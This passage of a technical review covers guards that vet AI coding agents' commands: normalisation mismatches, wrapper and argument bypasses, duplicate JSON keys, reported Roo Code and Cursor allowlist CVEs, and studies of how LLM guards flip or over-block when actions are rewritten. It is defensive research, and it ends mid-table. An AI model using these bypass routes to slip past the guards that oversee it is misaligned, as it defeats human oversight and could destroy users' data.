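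Normalising too much also causes errors. If the guard applies NFKC and the tool does not, the guard treats notes called "x2" and "x²" as the same note, so an "allow" rule for one also covers the other. NFKC also turns a non-breaking space into an ordinary one, so the guard may read two words where the shell reads one, if that shell doesn't count a non-breaking space as a blank. The annex warns against applying the compatibility forms blindly to arbitrary text. The guard should treat two strings as the same exactly when its executor does.

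ASCII text, which covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, stays the same in all four normalisation forms, so normalising won't alter an ordinary `ls` or `echo`. Joining two normalised strings can produce one that isn't normalised, so if a tool assembles a name from parts, the guard should normalise the finished name. The two programs also need compatible versions of Unicode, since an older version may handle newly added characters differently.

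### Look-alike letters

The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look alike in most fonts, but they are not equivalent, so normalisation leaves them distinct. An executor will usually reject a verb containing a Cyrillic letter as an unknown command. The greater risk is that a lookalike name misleads the person who approves the call. If the agent asks to overwrite a note whose name looks exactly like "plan", the user may approve without realising that it's a different note.

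The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) defines a test for whether two strings look alike. A program computes a "skeleton" for each string by converting it to NFD, removing characters that are normally invisible, replacing each remaining character with a standard representative of its look-alikes, and converting to NFD again. For left-to-right text, two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. For text in scripts such as Hebrew or Arabic, the program must first put the characters in display order. Checking only for mixed alphabets would miss some look-alikes, such as a version of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic.

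A skeleton is only for detection, because replacing names with their skeletons would merge notes that the tool keeps separate. Permanently removing invisible characters can also change meaning. In the standard's Persian example, one such character distinguishes the word for "names" from the phrase "a letter". Developers can't treat look-alike detection as a continuation of normalisation either, because the official table of look-alikes and NFKC give different results for some characters. The blogger paultendo found 31 of them in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. When the guard finds a suspicious look-alike, it can reject the name or ask the user, explaining which character is unusual.

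### Paths and web addresses

A file usually has many paths. `report.txt`, `./report.txt` and `old/../report.txt` can all name the same file, because a single dot stands for the current folder and two dots stand for the folder above it. A relative path also depends on the folder where the command runs, and agents often run `cd`, which changes what every later relative path refers to.

Suppose a guard lets the agent read any file whose path starts with `/work/notes/`. The path `/work/notes/../private/diary.txt` passes that check but leads to a different folder. Simplifying the path to `/work/private/diary.txt` before the comparison catches this case. Symbolic links are folder entries that point to another location, and the guard cannot resolve them from the text of the path. If `/work/notes/today` is a link, it might point anywhere on the disk. Links can also make the simplified path wrong.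 If `old` is a link to a folder elsewhere, the operating system may treat `old/..` as the parent of that folder. The guard therefore has to use the operating system to find where a path leads, and that location can change before the command runs.

File systems also differ in how they handle letter case. Many treat `Report.txt` and `report.txt` as one file, and many others treat them as two. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* lists a Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-59944, under improper handling of case sensitivity and gives version 1.7 as the fix.

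Web addresses can encode a character as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), the standard also known as RFC 3986, specifies that encoding a letter, a digit or any of four punctuation marks this way does not change which resource an address identifies. `/notes/my-plan`, `/notes/my%2Dplan` and `/notes/my%2dplan` therefore identify the same resource, but a rule that compares raw text treats them as three different addresses.

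Software does not follow the standard consistently. When a developer asked whether a program should decode an encoded dot before resolving a path, Fielding (2014), who co-wrote the standard, replied that the program could normalise it, reject it for security reasons or process it unchanged. Gibson (2017) complained that the newer URL Standard apparently let servers treat the three spellings above as distinct, although software between the client and the server normalises them. Someone writing a guard for a tool that fetches web pages can't determine from either standard what a particular server will do.

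RFC 3986's methods for comparing addresses also suit allowlists better than denylists. In the wording that Gibson quotes, they are meant "to minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives". A false positive means judging two different addresses to be the same, and a false negative means failing to recognise that two addresses are equivalent. An allowlist built on such a comparison never lets a different address through, and at worst triggers a prompt for an equivalent one. With a denylist, each remaining false negative could let a forbidden address through.

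### Repeated keys in JSON

Many tool calls arrive as JSON, a text format in which each value has a name, or key. It might seem to avoid these problems because it has no separators to hide and no variables to expand. But it has an ambiguity too. Consider this call to the notes tool:

`{"action": "show", "name": "plan", "action": "delete"}`

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the standard known as RFC 8259, says that names in an object "SHOULD be unique", which is a strong recommendation but not a requirement. If a name is repeated, the behaviour of the receiving software is unpredictable, according to the standard. Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return all the values. If the action is given twice and the guard keeps the first value while the executor keeps the last, the guard approves a `show` and the executor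 deletes the note.

Some programs keep the first value. Hatlen (2017), in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, reported that MySQL 8.0.2 did so and asked for it to keep the last value instead. The ambiguity is unlikely to disappear from the format. In October 2025 somebody reported the recommendation that names be unique as an error because ECMA-404, the other specification of JSON, doesn't require it, and RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records that a reviewer rejected the report the next day. A guard can avoid the problem by refusing any call with a repeated key. Few legitimate calls should need one, so this rule should rarely block legitimate work, which is seldom true of strict rules for shell commands.

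### Trimming and a longer pattern

When a leading space defeats a rule, the obvious repair is to trim the line and extend the pattern, which catches more commands but not all of them. If the notes guard trims the line and ignores case, it catches three of the six deletions instead of one. Adding `remove` to the pattern raises that to four. A further pattern for `; delete ` would still miss `show plan;delete plan`, which has no space after the semicolon.

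The variations multiply. Both verbs have six letters, and each letter can be a capital or not, which gives 2 × 64 = 128 spellings. Each can have a space in front or not, and can stand alone or follow `show plan;`, which makes 512 lines that delete the same note. Four conversions handle all of them: splitting the line at semicolons, trimming each piece, putting the verb in lower case and replacing the alias. The order matters, because if the guard trims before it splits, the second command keeps its leading space and the original fault returns. These conversions do not change the sentence "Please get rid of the note called plan".

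Collapsing every run of whitespace into one space before checking a command can hide where one command ends and the next begins. Text-matching libraries count a line break as whitespace, but the shell treats it as a command separator. If `ls` and `echo hello` are on separate lines, collapsing the line break produces `ls echo hello`, which looks like a request to list two files. The guard then checks that single command, while the shell runs the original two.

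Roo Code's history shows that fixing one reported form of a command can leave others open. The patch reproduced in SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54377* splits the text at each of the three common kinds of line break and sends each line through the existing parser. That closed the reported gap, but the existing parser had others. Tenable's *CVE-2025-57771* describes a flaw involving a different separator and process substitution, a feature that runs a command and presents its output as a file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) describes another involving the expansion of variables. The third advisory came out 44 days after the first.

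Cursor's allowlist had a similar series of flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* describes a flaw in how it handled command substitution. This came before the expansion flaw fixed in 2.0. Later, Lutra Security's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) reported that some shell built-in commands ran without being on the list and could change settings that trusted commands rely on.

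| Product | Fixed in version | What the check had handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 3.23.19 | line breaks |
| Roo Code | 3.25.5 | a single `&`, and process substitution |
| Roo Code | 3.26.0 | expansion of variables |
| Cursor | 1.3 | command substitution |
| Cursor | 2.0 | another kind of expansion |
| Cursor | 2.3 | commands built into the shell |

Part of this pattern may come from publicity, since one advisory encourages other researchers to look at the same component. The list also leaves out any forms that the developers found and closed themselves. But all six flaws concern constructs described in the shell's documentation, so a developer working through it could have found them without waiting for reports. The results for the more careful parsers in Li's tests also showed that this effort is worthwhile.

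A much simpler guard could hold every line that contains a character with a special meaning. POSIX lists these characters, which include separators, quotation marks, dollar signs and redirection symbols, plus some that are special only in certain positions. The guard would then only have to read plain words separated by spaces, and most of the differences described here could not arise. But it would be very hard to work with, because it would hold every line in which an agent joins its habitual `cd` to the main command with `&&`.

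## Rules that judge a command by its first word

After a guard splits a line into commands, it must judge each one. The simplest way is a head-verb rule, which checks only the first word. With `show` on its allowlist and `delete` on its denylist, the guard allows every command that starts with `show` and blocks every command that starts with `delete`.

### Why these rules are popular

A rule that checks only a command's first word takes one line to write and one lookup to apply. OpenAI's Codex uses a slightly longer version called a prefix rule, which pairs a list of leading words with a decision. Each position in the list can hold one word or several alternatives, so one rule can match `pr` followed by either `view` or `list`. The extra words help with programs such as `git`, where the second word selects the operation. They let a rule distinguish `git status`, which only reports on a project,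 from `git push`, which publishes changes to it.

Short rules also fit in an approval prompt. After a person approves a command, the product can offer to allow all later commands that start with the same word or two. Codex suggests such a prefix, and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully before accepting. This is hard to do because the prefix doesn't show what else it would permit. A user of the notes tool who sees `show plan` and chooses "always allow `show`" has also allowed `show plan to=backup`, which overwrites the note "backup".

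Anthropic's Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything that the saved rule would allow. The documentation has separate instructions for two kinds of command whose first word is a poor guide to what they will do: commands that start with a wrapper, and `find` commands with an action such as deleting the files they find.

### The argument for the first word

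The case for head-verb rules can be written as a short argument:

1. The first word of a command names the program that will run.
2. The program fixes the effect.
3. So the first word fixes the effect.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Both premises are true for `list` in the notes tool, because the word always selects the same operation, which takes no arguments. A head-verb rule is therefore adequate for `list`. For many other commands, at least one premise is false, and the fix depends on which one.

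### When the first word isn't the program

Suppose the notes tool gains a wrapper called `again`, which runs another command a given number of times. `again 1 delete plan` deletes the note, but its first word is `again`, so a denylist containing only `delete` lets it run. An allowlist without `again` holds this command, but it also holds harmless ones such as `again 1 list`. In the worst case, the owner adds `again` to the allowlist because repeating a command sounds harmless, which allows every command in the tool to run through `again`.

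Shells have many wrappers with ordinary uses, such as timing a command or changing a setting for one run. A guard can be programmed to skip specific wrappers and their options, then check the command inside as if it stood alone. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, the documentation of a guard for agents that help maintain open-source projects, describes this method for five wrappers: `env`, `command`, `exec`, `nohup` and `time`.

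To skip a wrapper's options, the guard must distinguish those that take a value from those that don't. For example, `env -u LANG ls` removes the variable `LANG` from the program's environment and then runs `ls`. A guard that doesn't account for the value after `-u` will treat `LANG` as the program. Magpie doesn't skip `command` in `command -v git`, because that line only looks up where `git` is and runs nothing. If the guard cannot parse a wrapper's options, it refuses the line.

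The guard also has to handle a shell started to run a string of text, since the string can contain a whole command line. Magpie checks that string as a separate command line, but only one level deep. If the string starts another shell whose own string names `git` or GitHub's command-line tool, the guard refuses it. It also refuses commands whose name isn't plain text, because a variable there could expand to anything. These choices are sensible, but they take several dense paragraphs to explain, and head-verb rules were originally attractive because they fit on one line.

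Aliases are a simpler exception to the first premise. A guard can translate the notes tool's aliases because the list is fixed, but a shell user can define new ones at any time, so a shell guard needs the current list or has to stop the shell from using aliases.

The commands `ls` and `/bin/ls` normally run the same program, so a guard can drop the folder and compare only the last part of the path. This stops a denylisted program from getting past the guard when a command gives its full path, but on an allowlist it would approve any file called `ls`, including one that an attacker has placed in the project. Li's ShellPlan therefore requires every program it runs to be outside the project folder. Jing's gate also takes a fingerprint of the program's contents when a command gives its path, so a different program with the same name doesn't pass as the original.

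With enough work, a guard can find the real program in most command lines and hold the rest, so the first premise is close to true for the lines it allows.

### When the program doesn't fix the effect

`show plan to=backup` violates the second premise. A rule for `show` doesn't account for `to=`, which makes the command write. A better parser can't help, because the guard and the executor already parse the line the same way.

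Command-line programs have several features of this kind. Li groups them by how the arguments cause harm:

- An option or a second operand (an argument that isn't an option, such as a file name) tells a reading program to write its output to a file.
- An option names another program to start, or an argument contains a small script that can start one.
- A variable set at the start of the line changes where the program writes or which settings it loads.

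Li built 55 active test cases from such features, using only programs that the read-only policy allows by name. Of these cases, 18 start another program. Each of the eight coding agents tested allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55 cases.

These features are rarely secret. Chen and Lin looked at whether people who write denylists overlook commands because their dangerous uses are obscure. They compared each command's abilities with its entry in TLDR pages, a community collection of short summaries of common uses. Of the commands whose summaries mentioned the dangerous operation, 40.1% got past at least one list that tried to block that operation, compared with 5.7% of those whose summaries didn't. This is the opposite of what we would expect if obscurity were the main problem.

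A likelier reason is that people need these programs for other things. Chen and Lin found 35 commands that could perform more than one of the seven file operations they studied. These commands got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for the 109 single-operation commands. Chen and Lin take this as evidence that owners deliberately leave versatile commands off their lists. Part of the gap may exist because a command that can perform three operations has three chances to get past a list. Whatever the cause, a rule that checks only the first word makes the owner choose between blocking a program's harmless uses and permitting its harmful ones.

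Prefix rules reduce the problem for programs where the second word of the command selects the operation, but a rule that matches only the first two words does not check the words after them. Some programs also accept options before the operation, so the operation is not always the second word.

### Blocking a search for a dangerous word

An owner who has seen a wrapper get past a rule that checks only the first word may search the whole line for the dangerous word instead. That catches `again 1 delete plan`, but it also stops commands that only mention deletion.

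*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) gives three realistic cases. In one, an agent searches documentation for the text of a command that deletes part of a computing cluster. In another, it uses `echo` to print the same text. In the third, it downloads a help page whose address contains the name of a publishing command. A rule that searches the whole line for forbidden phrases would block all three, even though none of them deletes or publishes anything. This is a problem for coding agents because much of their work involves reading about commands.

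A strict head-verb rule handles the `echo` case correctly, since `echo` is the first word and the rest is text to print. But it still blocks some harmless commands. Wang mentions a digital wallet program that can either read a balance or send money. A rule that blocks the program by name also blocks balance checks.

To avoid both errors, the guard has to identify which words are commands and which are data, and that can depend on the rest of the line. Text that `echo` prints is harmless on a screen, but if the line passes it to a shell, the shell runs it. Wang concedes that CAVA needs more coverage of data that moves through pipes and scripts.

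### CAVA and the canonical action record

CAVA stands for Canonical Action Verification and Attestation. It replaces the first word with a record of what the command is supposed to do. Wang writes the record for an event *a* as

C(*a*) = (*v*, *r*, *e*, *o*, *k*, *S*, τ, *u*, *m*)

The table explains the nine fields and shows how a CAVA-style guard might fill them in for `show plan to=backup`.

| Field | Meaning | Possible value |
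|---|---|---|
| *v* | version of the record format | 1 |
| *r* | kind of system that produced the event | notes tool |
| *e* | program or tool | `show` |
| *o* | normalised operation | overwrite |
| *k* | risk category | data change |
| *S* | systems affected | the user's notes |
| τ | whether the action is reversible | no |
| *u* | target | the note "backup" |
| *m* | limited extra details from the software that captured the event | empty |

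The policy can now refer to overwriting a note, whatever command causes it. CAVA also looks for broader patterns, such as making data public or weakening a security control, so an owner can write one rule for public sharing instead of one for each file-sharing service.

Filling in the operation and the target is the hard part, because someone has to specify for CAVA that `to=` turns `show` into an overwrite. Otherwise, its structured record would list an ordinary read of "plan", the same mistake the head-verb rule makes.

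#### Receipts for approvals

CAVA next computes a fingerprint of the action, F(*a*) = H(canon(C(*a*))). Here canon writes selected fields of the record C(*a*) in a fixed order, and H is a hash function, which turns the result into a short code that, in practice, is different for every input. When a person approves the action, CAVA stores the decision in a receipt tied to that fingerprint. Anyone with the receipt can recompute its hash to check whether somebody has altered it.

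If the user approves `delete plan`, the receipt should also cover `remove plan`, because both reduce to the same action. It should not cover `delete budget`, which has a different target. In one of Wang's test cases, the agent has approval to publish code to one branch of a project and tries to reuse it for another branch. The fingerprints differ, so CAVA should reject the receipt.

This depends on which fields the fingerprint includes. If it leaves out the target, approval to delete one note covers every note. If it includes incidental details, a harmless change of spelling cancels the approval. Wang considers it a critical defect if two materially different actions share a fingerprint. Wang also describes a stricter form of approval, which lapses if the policy, the agent's session or the person responsible changes, or when a time limit passes. A valid receipt still shows only what somebody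 approved, not whether the decision was a good one.

#### The comparison with simpler rules

Wang compared CAVA with two simpler methods, one that matches the raw text and one that looks at the first program name and the word next to it. The benchmark has 96 starting scenarios, which Wang expanded into 384 variants by writing them as shell commands, tool calls, browser actions and records from hosted agents. A score of 1 means a method got every case right.

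| Test | Checks listed | Raw text | First words | CAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalent forms get the same identity | 12 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| different actions stay separate | 8 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| catches actions inside wrappers | 14 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| leaves harmless mentions alone | 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| ties approval to the right action | 8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
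| reproduces receipts | 8, shared with the next row | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| detects altered receipts | shared with the row above | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| gives comparable results across systems | 16 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| recognises broader risk patterns | 6 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

The counts in Wang's description of the test suites add up to 79, so the scores rest on much less evidence than the figure of 384 suggests. Some of the 79 are ablations, which examine CAVA with one part removed. Wang expects that CAVA would catch no wrapped actions without its wrapper parsing.

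Several of the zeros were certain in advance. Comparing raw text cannot give two different spellings the same identity, and a method that issues no receipts cannot reproduce them. The wrapper result is more informative because real products use prefix rules, but the rules Wang tested don't look past any wrappers. Magpie's guard does look past wrappers, and comparing against a guard of that kind would have been a harder test.

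CAVA's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere, because Wang wrote the test cases and decided the right answers. Li, by contrast, checked verdicts against what each command did when it ran. Wang acknowledges this limitation, describing the results as "regression evidence for the representative corpus" and calling for test cases from other people.

Wang also has a commercial interest as an employee of Ond Holdings, and the paper promotes OSuite, a paid product that uses CAVA. The record format, the receipt checker and a sample of the tests are public, but the production parsers are not. Outsiders can therefore check whether a receipt is intact, but not how well the commercial version recognises actions. The benchmark makes a good case that a guard should recognise the same action under several names, but it doesn't show that CAVA can do so for commands Wang didn't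 choose.

### Listing the arguments a program may take

The remedy for the second premise is a positive argument specification. For each program on the allowlist, the owner lists the permitted options and how many operands the program may take. The guard escalates everything else. For the notes tool, the whole specification could look like this:

| Command | Names allowed | Options allowed | Decision if the arguments fit |
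|---|---|---|---|
| `list` | none | none | allow |
| `show` | exactly one | none | allow |
| `delete` | exactly one | none | ask |

`show plan` fits the rule and runs. `show plan to=backup` doesn't fit, because `to=` isn't on the list of options, so the tool asks the user. The guard needs no information about what `to=` does. If the developer later adds an option called `append=`, which also changes a note, the guard asks about that too, with no change to its rules. A negative rule, such as "ask if `show` has `to=`", would miss the new option until somebody updated the rule. The handwritten checks for particular programs in one of the products Li tested had this weakness.

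ShellPlan has positive specifications for 20 utilities, including `find` and six read-only operations of `git`. If an inspection program writes to its second operand, the specification permits only one operand. If a search program has an option that starts another program, the specification rejects that option. Variables set at the start of a line may change only the language, the time zone and the display.

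ShellPlan checks the arguments twice, once before the run and again after expanding variables and file patterns. A command that appeared to have one operand may have two after expansion, and the second could be the file that the program overwrites.

With these specifications, ShellPlan permitted none of the 55 argument cases, while the early prototype permitted 32. It still allowed the four harmless control commands that the specifications covered. The specifications are the most plausible explanation for the improvement because parsing errors play no part in these 55 cases, though other parts of ShellPlan may have changed between the two versions. Li wrote both the defence and the tests, so the result does not show that the specifications cover every dangerous argument.

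### The work of maintaining specifications

Someone has to read the manual for every program on the list and decide which options are safe. The guard also needs a record of which options take a value, because the word after such an option isn't an operand. If the record is wrong, the guard may treat a second file name as an option's value and let the program overwrite that file. Li compared 1,213 options with the behaviour of the real programs, and found nine mismatches in an early round and none in the last.

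That audit covered particular versions of the programs on Linux. Programs with the same name can accept different options on another system, and Li's collection of everyday commands included three options that exist only on macOS. An update can also change what an existing option does. A positive specification automatically holds an unfamiliar option, but it keeps allowing an existing one whose meaning has changed, so the owner has to repeat the audit after updates.

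Moving whole sets of rules between systems is harder still. Jing reviewed 82 Windows benchmark cases that needed a manual check or seemed to have no Linux counterpart. Jing could re-express 43 of them for Linux by looking at each case's purpose instead of its command's name. One case took on the opposite meaning even though it was translated faithfully.

ShellPlan also interrupts the owner over harmless commands. On Li's set of everyday commands, it held 12 of the 161 harmless ones and allowed none of the 316 that weren't read-only. It held a larger share of read-only steps in recordings of real agent sessions, 221 of 564. Of these, 130 were `cd` and 68 were `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file. A specification for `nl` would fix those 68, but fixing `cd` would require the guard to keep track of the current folder, which is a larger change.

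Denylists take more work to complete than positive specifications. Chen and Lin's average of 217 extra commands was for lists meant to stop an agent from reading certain files. Stopping writes took 97 extra commands, and stopping deletions took 54. These figures come from a single standard Linux installation and are minimums, since the search may have missed some commands. Each new program on the machine can make a denylist longer. A positive specification needs a new entry only when the owner wants to let the agent use another program without asking, and until someone writes that entry, the agent has to ask.

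For some programs, a useful specification isn't feasible. An interpreter such as Python takes a program as its input, and that program can do almost anything, so no short list of options will limit it to reading data. ShellPlan escalates all interpreters, along with programs designed to pass commands to other programs.

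## The same action as a structured call, as code and as a sentence

A list of permitted arguments helps a guard that follows written rules, but many guards are language models. They read the proposed call, usually with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps, and decide whether it should run. The strongest general-purpose models come close to recognising a deletion however the agent writes it, but several smaller models that developers trained specially for the job do much worse.

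### Three places where the wording can change

Take a user who wants to get rid of the note "plan".

- The user can word the request differently. "Delete my plan note" and "I don't need the plan note any more, please remove it" both lead the agent to issue `delete plan`.
- The agent can write the action differently, for example as a structured call with named fields, as a line of Python or as a shell command.
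- The tool can accept a sentence, which a model inside the tool turns into a command after the guard has checked it.

In the first two cases, the guard receives the whole action, so a different verdict is a failure of form-invariance. In the third, the guard gives its verdict before the command exists.

### How ToolRosetta rewrites an action

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built ToolRosetta to test the second case. They started from TS-Bench, a collection of agent steps that each contain the user's request, the history so far, the proposed action, the available tools and a label of safe or unsafe. The main results use two parts of it. In AgentDojo, 352 of the 1,220 steps are unsafe, usually because of an instruction that an attacker planted earlier in the history. In AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, 512 of the 718 steps are unsafe.

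In the original steps the agent writes a short piece of reasoning, then the name of a tool, then its arguments in JSON. ToolRosetta keeps the reasoning and rewrites the rest. Applied to the notes tool, the four forms would look like this:

| Form | The action |
|---|---|
| structured call | tool `delete`, arguments `{"name": "plan"}` |
| Python | tool `execute_python`, code `delete(name="plan")` |
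| shell | tool `execute_bash`, command `delete --name plan` |
| prose | "I will now get rid of the note called plan." |

A program wrote the Python and shell versions, parsed each one back, and accepted only those that yielded exactly the original tool and arguments. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the prose versions, which had to contain every argument word for word and leave out the tool's name. Each version keeps the original call's label because the action is the same.

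The full results cover five general-purpose models and five specialised guards. An eleventh set comes from running Gemini 3.8 Flash with the user's request left out.

### Why a placebo comes off the total

A model may change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the action's form. Some hosted models give different answers to the same input on different runs, and any edit can change a close decision. ToolRosetta therefore includes two placebos. One adds a space to the end of the action. The other leaves the action unchanged and adds the definition of a Python tool to the list of tools, because an agent can write its action as code only if it has a tool that runs code.

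A flip is a verdict that differs from the verdict on the original step. The adjusted flip rate is the flip rate for a new form minus the flip rate for the matching placebo. TS-Guard, one of the specialised guards, flipped on 19.4% of AgentDojo steps in shell form and about 3.8% with the placebo, which leaves 15.6 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick flipped on 6.8% in shell form and 4.2% with the placebo, which leaves 2.6 points. Without the subtraction, most of Llama's flips would be wrongly attributed to the shell form.

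The placebo isn't a perfect match for the shell form because the tool it adds runs Python. A guard that treats every shell call as risky would score as sensitive to form. That rule is understandable, since a shell can do far more than a notes tool, but it still blocks harmless commands.

### Flip rates for each guard and form

These are the adjusted flip rates on AgentDojo, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. The first five guards are general-purpose models and the last five are specialised.

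| Guard | Python | Shell | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no flips | no flips | no flips |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 [−0.7, 1.4] | 0.6 [−0.5, 1.7] | 1.9 [0.9, 2.8] |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 [−0.1, 0.6] | 0.2 [−0.2, 0.6] | −0.1 [−0.6, 0.4] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 [1.2, 4.0] | 2.6 [1.3, 4.1] | 2.9 [1.5, 4.3] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2 [0.2, 2.3] | 1.8 [0.9, 2.8] | 0.7 [−0.4, 1.9] |
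| StepGuard | 1.2 [0.4, 1.9] | 1.1 [0.3, 1.8] | rejects it |
| TS-Guard | 5.1 [3.4, 6.8] | 15.6 [12.8, 18.2] | 2.2 [1.0, 3.7] |
| AgentDoG | 10.8 [8.9, 12.6] | 18.8 [16.5, 21.1] | rejects it |
| ShieldAgent | 14.4 [12.2, 16.8] | 22.5 [20.0, 25.1] | rejects it |
| Safiron | 9.7 [7.9, 11.7] | 43.1 [39.8, 46.6] | rejects it |

On AgentHarm four of the specialised guards moved less, while StepGuard moved slightly more:

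| Guard | Python | Shell | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.3 [−0.8, 1.4] | 0.3 [−1.3, 1.7] | 0.3 [−1.3, 1.8] |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7 [−0.5, 1.9] | 0.7 [−0.8, 2.3] | 1.4 [−0.1, 3.2] |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −0.1 [−1.2, 0.9] | 0.1 [−1.0, 1.4] | −0.3 [−1.1, 0.5] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.6 [1.5, 5.9] | 3.3 [1.3, 5.3] | 2.4 [0.6, 4.5] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.8 [−0.1, 3.6] | 1.8 [0.0, 3.8] | 3.0 [1.3, 4.8] |
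| StepGuard | 2.5 [0.4, 4.7] | 3.6 [1.3, 6.2] | rejects it |
| TS-Guard | 2.2 [0.5, 4.2] | 4.5 [2.3, 6.9] | −0.1 [−1.5, 1.3] |
| AgentDoG | 6.3 [3.9, 8.8] | 8.2 [5.5, 11.1] | rejects it |
| ShieldAgent | 5.6 [3.0, 8.4] | 4.7 [2.4, 7.6] | rejects it |
| Safiron | 4.6 [2.8, 6.4] | 22.8 [19.4, 26.4] | rejects it |

Part of the drop is a ceiling effect. AgentDoG already blocked 88% of the safe AgentHarm steps in their original form, and ShieldAgent blocked 77%, so there were few "allow" verdicts left that could change to "block".

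Four of the specialised guards take a tool name and its arguments as input, so a bare sentence causes an error before the model runs. A harness that treats this error as a refusal blocks the command, but one that carries on as if the check had passed would let every bare sentence through.

### Detection and false blocks

A flip can go either way, so the flip rate doesn't show whether a guard became stricter or laxer. The next table gives the share of safe AgentDojo steps each guard blocked and the share of unsafe steps it caught, with the change in percentage points when the action became a shell line.

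| Guard | False blocks, original | Change in shell form | Detection, original | Change in shell form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] | 98% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 [1.3, 3.9] | 99% | +0.3 [−0.6, 1.4] |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 [−1.5, −0.2] | 100% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 [−0.1, 3.1] | 90% | +1.7 [−0.9, 4.4] |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 [−0.4, 2.8] | 97% | +0.6 [−0.3, 1.8] |
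| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 [−0.9, 1.6] | 99% | 0.0 [−0.8, 0.9] |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 [17.7, 24.2] | 88% | +6.6 [3.7, 9.5] |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 [26.6, 33.1] | 100% | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 [23.5, 30.4] | 91% | +6.2 [3.8, 8.7] |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 [43.4, 50.6] | 31% | +34.9 [29.7, 40.7] |

Text-matching guards tend to let unfamiliar forms through, but these four specialised guards blocked many more steps, both safe and unsafe. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 safe steps and newly missed only three of the 352 unsafe ones. Its higher detection rate is not an improvement, because it became worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones. If a developer chose it for a coding agent because of its score with structured calls, it would block nearly three in ten harmless steps. On a third set of 4,826 steps, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call its home benchmark,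 TS-Guard's false-block rate rose by 37.8 points.

The general-purpose models' results also changed somewhat with the form of the command. On AgentHarm in shell form, Gemini's false-block rate rose by 3.4 points, or about seven of 206 safe steps, while Nemotron's fell by 5.8 points with no clear change in detection. On AgentDojo in prose form, Llama's detection rate rose by 6.9 points and Claude's false-block rate rose by 2.4 points.

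Training on JSON doesn't explain the results. TS-Guard and StepGuard come from the same research group and both learned from JSON calls, but only TS-Guard's results changed much with the form of the command. TS-Guard also did far better with prose than with shell lines, although neither is JSON. StepGuard's training used pairs of different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to judge an action by what it does. It was accurate as well as consistent. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 95.7% accuracy on the AgentDojo steps and 73.8% on the AgentHarm steps, slightly above GPT-5.4 on both. Five specialised guards are too few to settle which property matters, and three of them, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, are at a disadvantage here because their developers built them to judge whole runs or plans, not single steps.

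### What a test without execution leaves open

Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't run any of the calls, and the tools that would run the Python and shell versions are fictional. They treat the forms as equivalent because their own parser recovers the same tool and arguments from each. Every shell line is one simple, carefully quoted command, so nothing in the test depends on separators, variables or wrappers. The results measure how a guard's judgement shifts with the form of a call when the meaning is plain, but they don't show whether a guard would misread a line by splitting it differently from a real shell, which was the main subject of Li's tests.

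The steps were not executed, so a missed unsafe step means that a check disagreed with a label, and nobody observed any harm. The false-block rates also don't show how much work would fail, since an agent may recover by trying another route. ToolRosetta uses one style per form, while real coding agents write longer scripts in many styles.

### Rewording the request instead

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) also tested the first case in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They used the same 1,220 AgentDojo steps, kept the action and history byte-identical, and changed only the user's request. They reworded each of the 58 distinct requests in six ways in English, including one version with typing errors, one very terse, one long and polite, and one written by a person. They also translated each request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and ran up to 19 guards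 on the results.

No general-purpose guard's average flip rate over the six English rewordings was more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. Among the guards that were affected, translation had a larger effect than rewording, and the effect tended to be larger for rarer languages. For nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average effect rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. Detection fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It fell most in Nemotron Nano 9B, whose detection rate for unsafe steps was 7.4 points lower when the request was in Amharic. Several mid-sized models blocked more harmless steps instead.

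The flips are spread unevenly across requests, which the averages don't show. When one request about a highly rated hotel in Paris was translated into Turkish, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. The published intervals are probably too narrow because they treat each agent run as independent, although many runs share a request.

### Why both findings can hold

Both studies use the same AgentDojo steps, so their adjusted flip rates can be compared side by side. The first two columns show averages over all the rewordings or languages each guard received.

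| Guard | Request reworded in English | Request translated | Action as prose | Action as a shell line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
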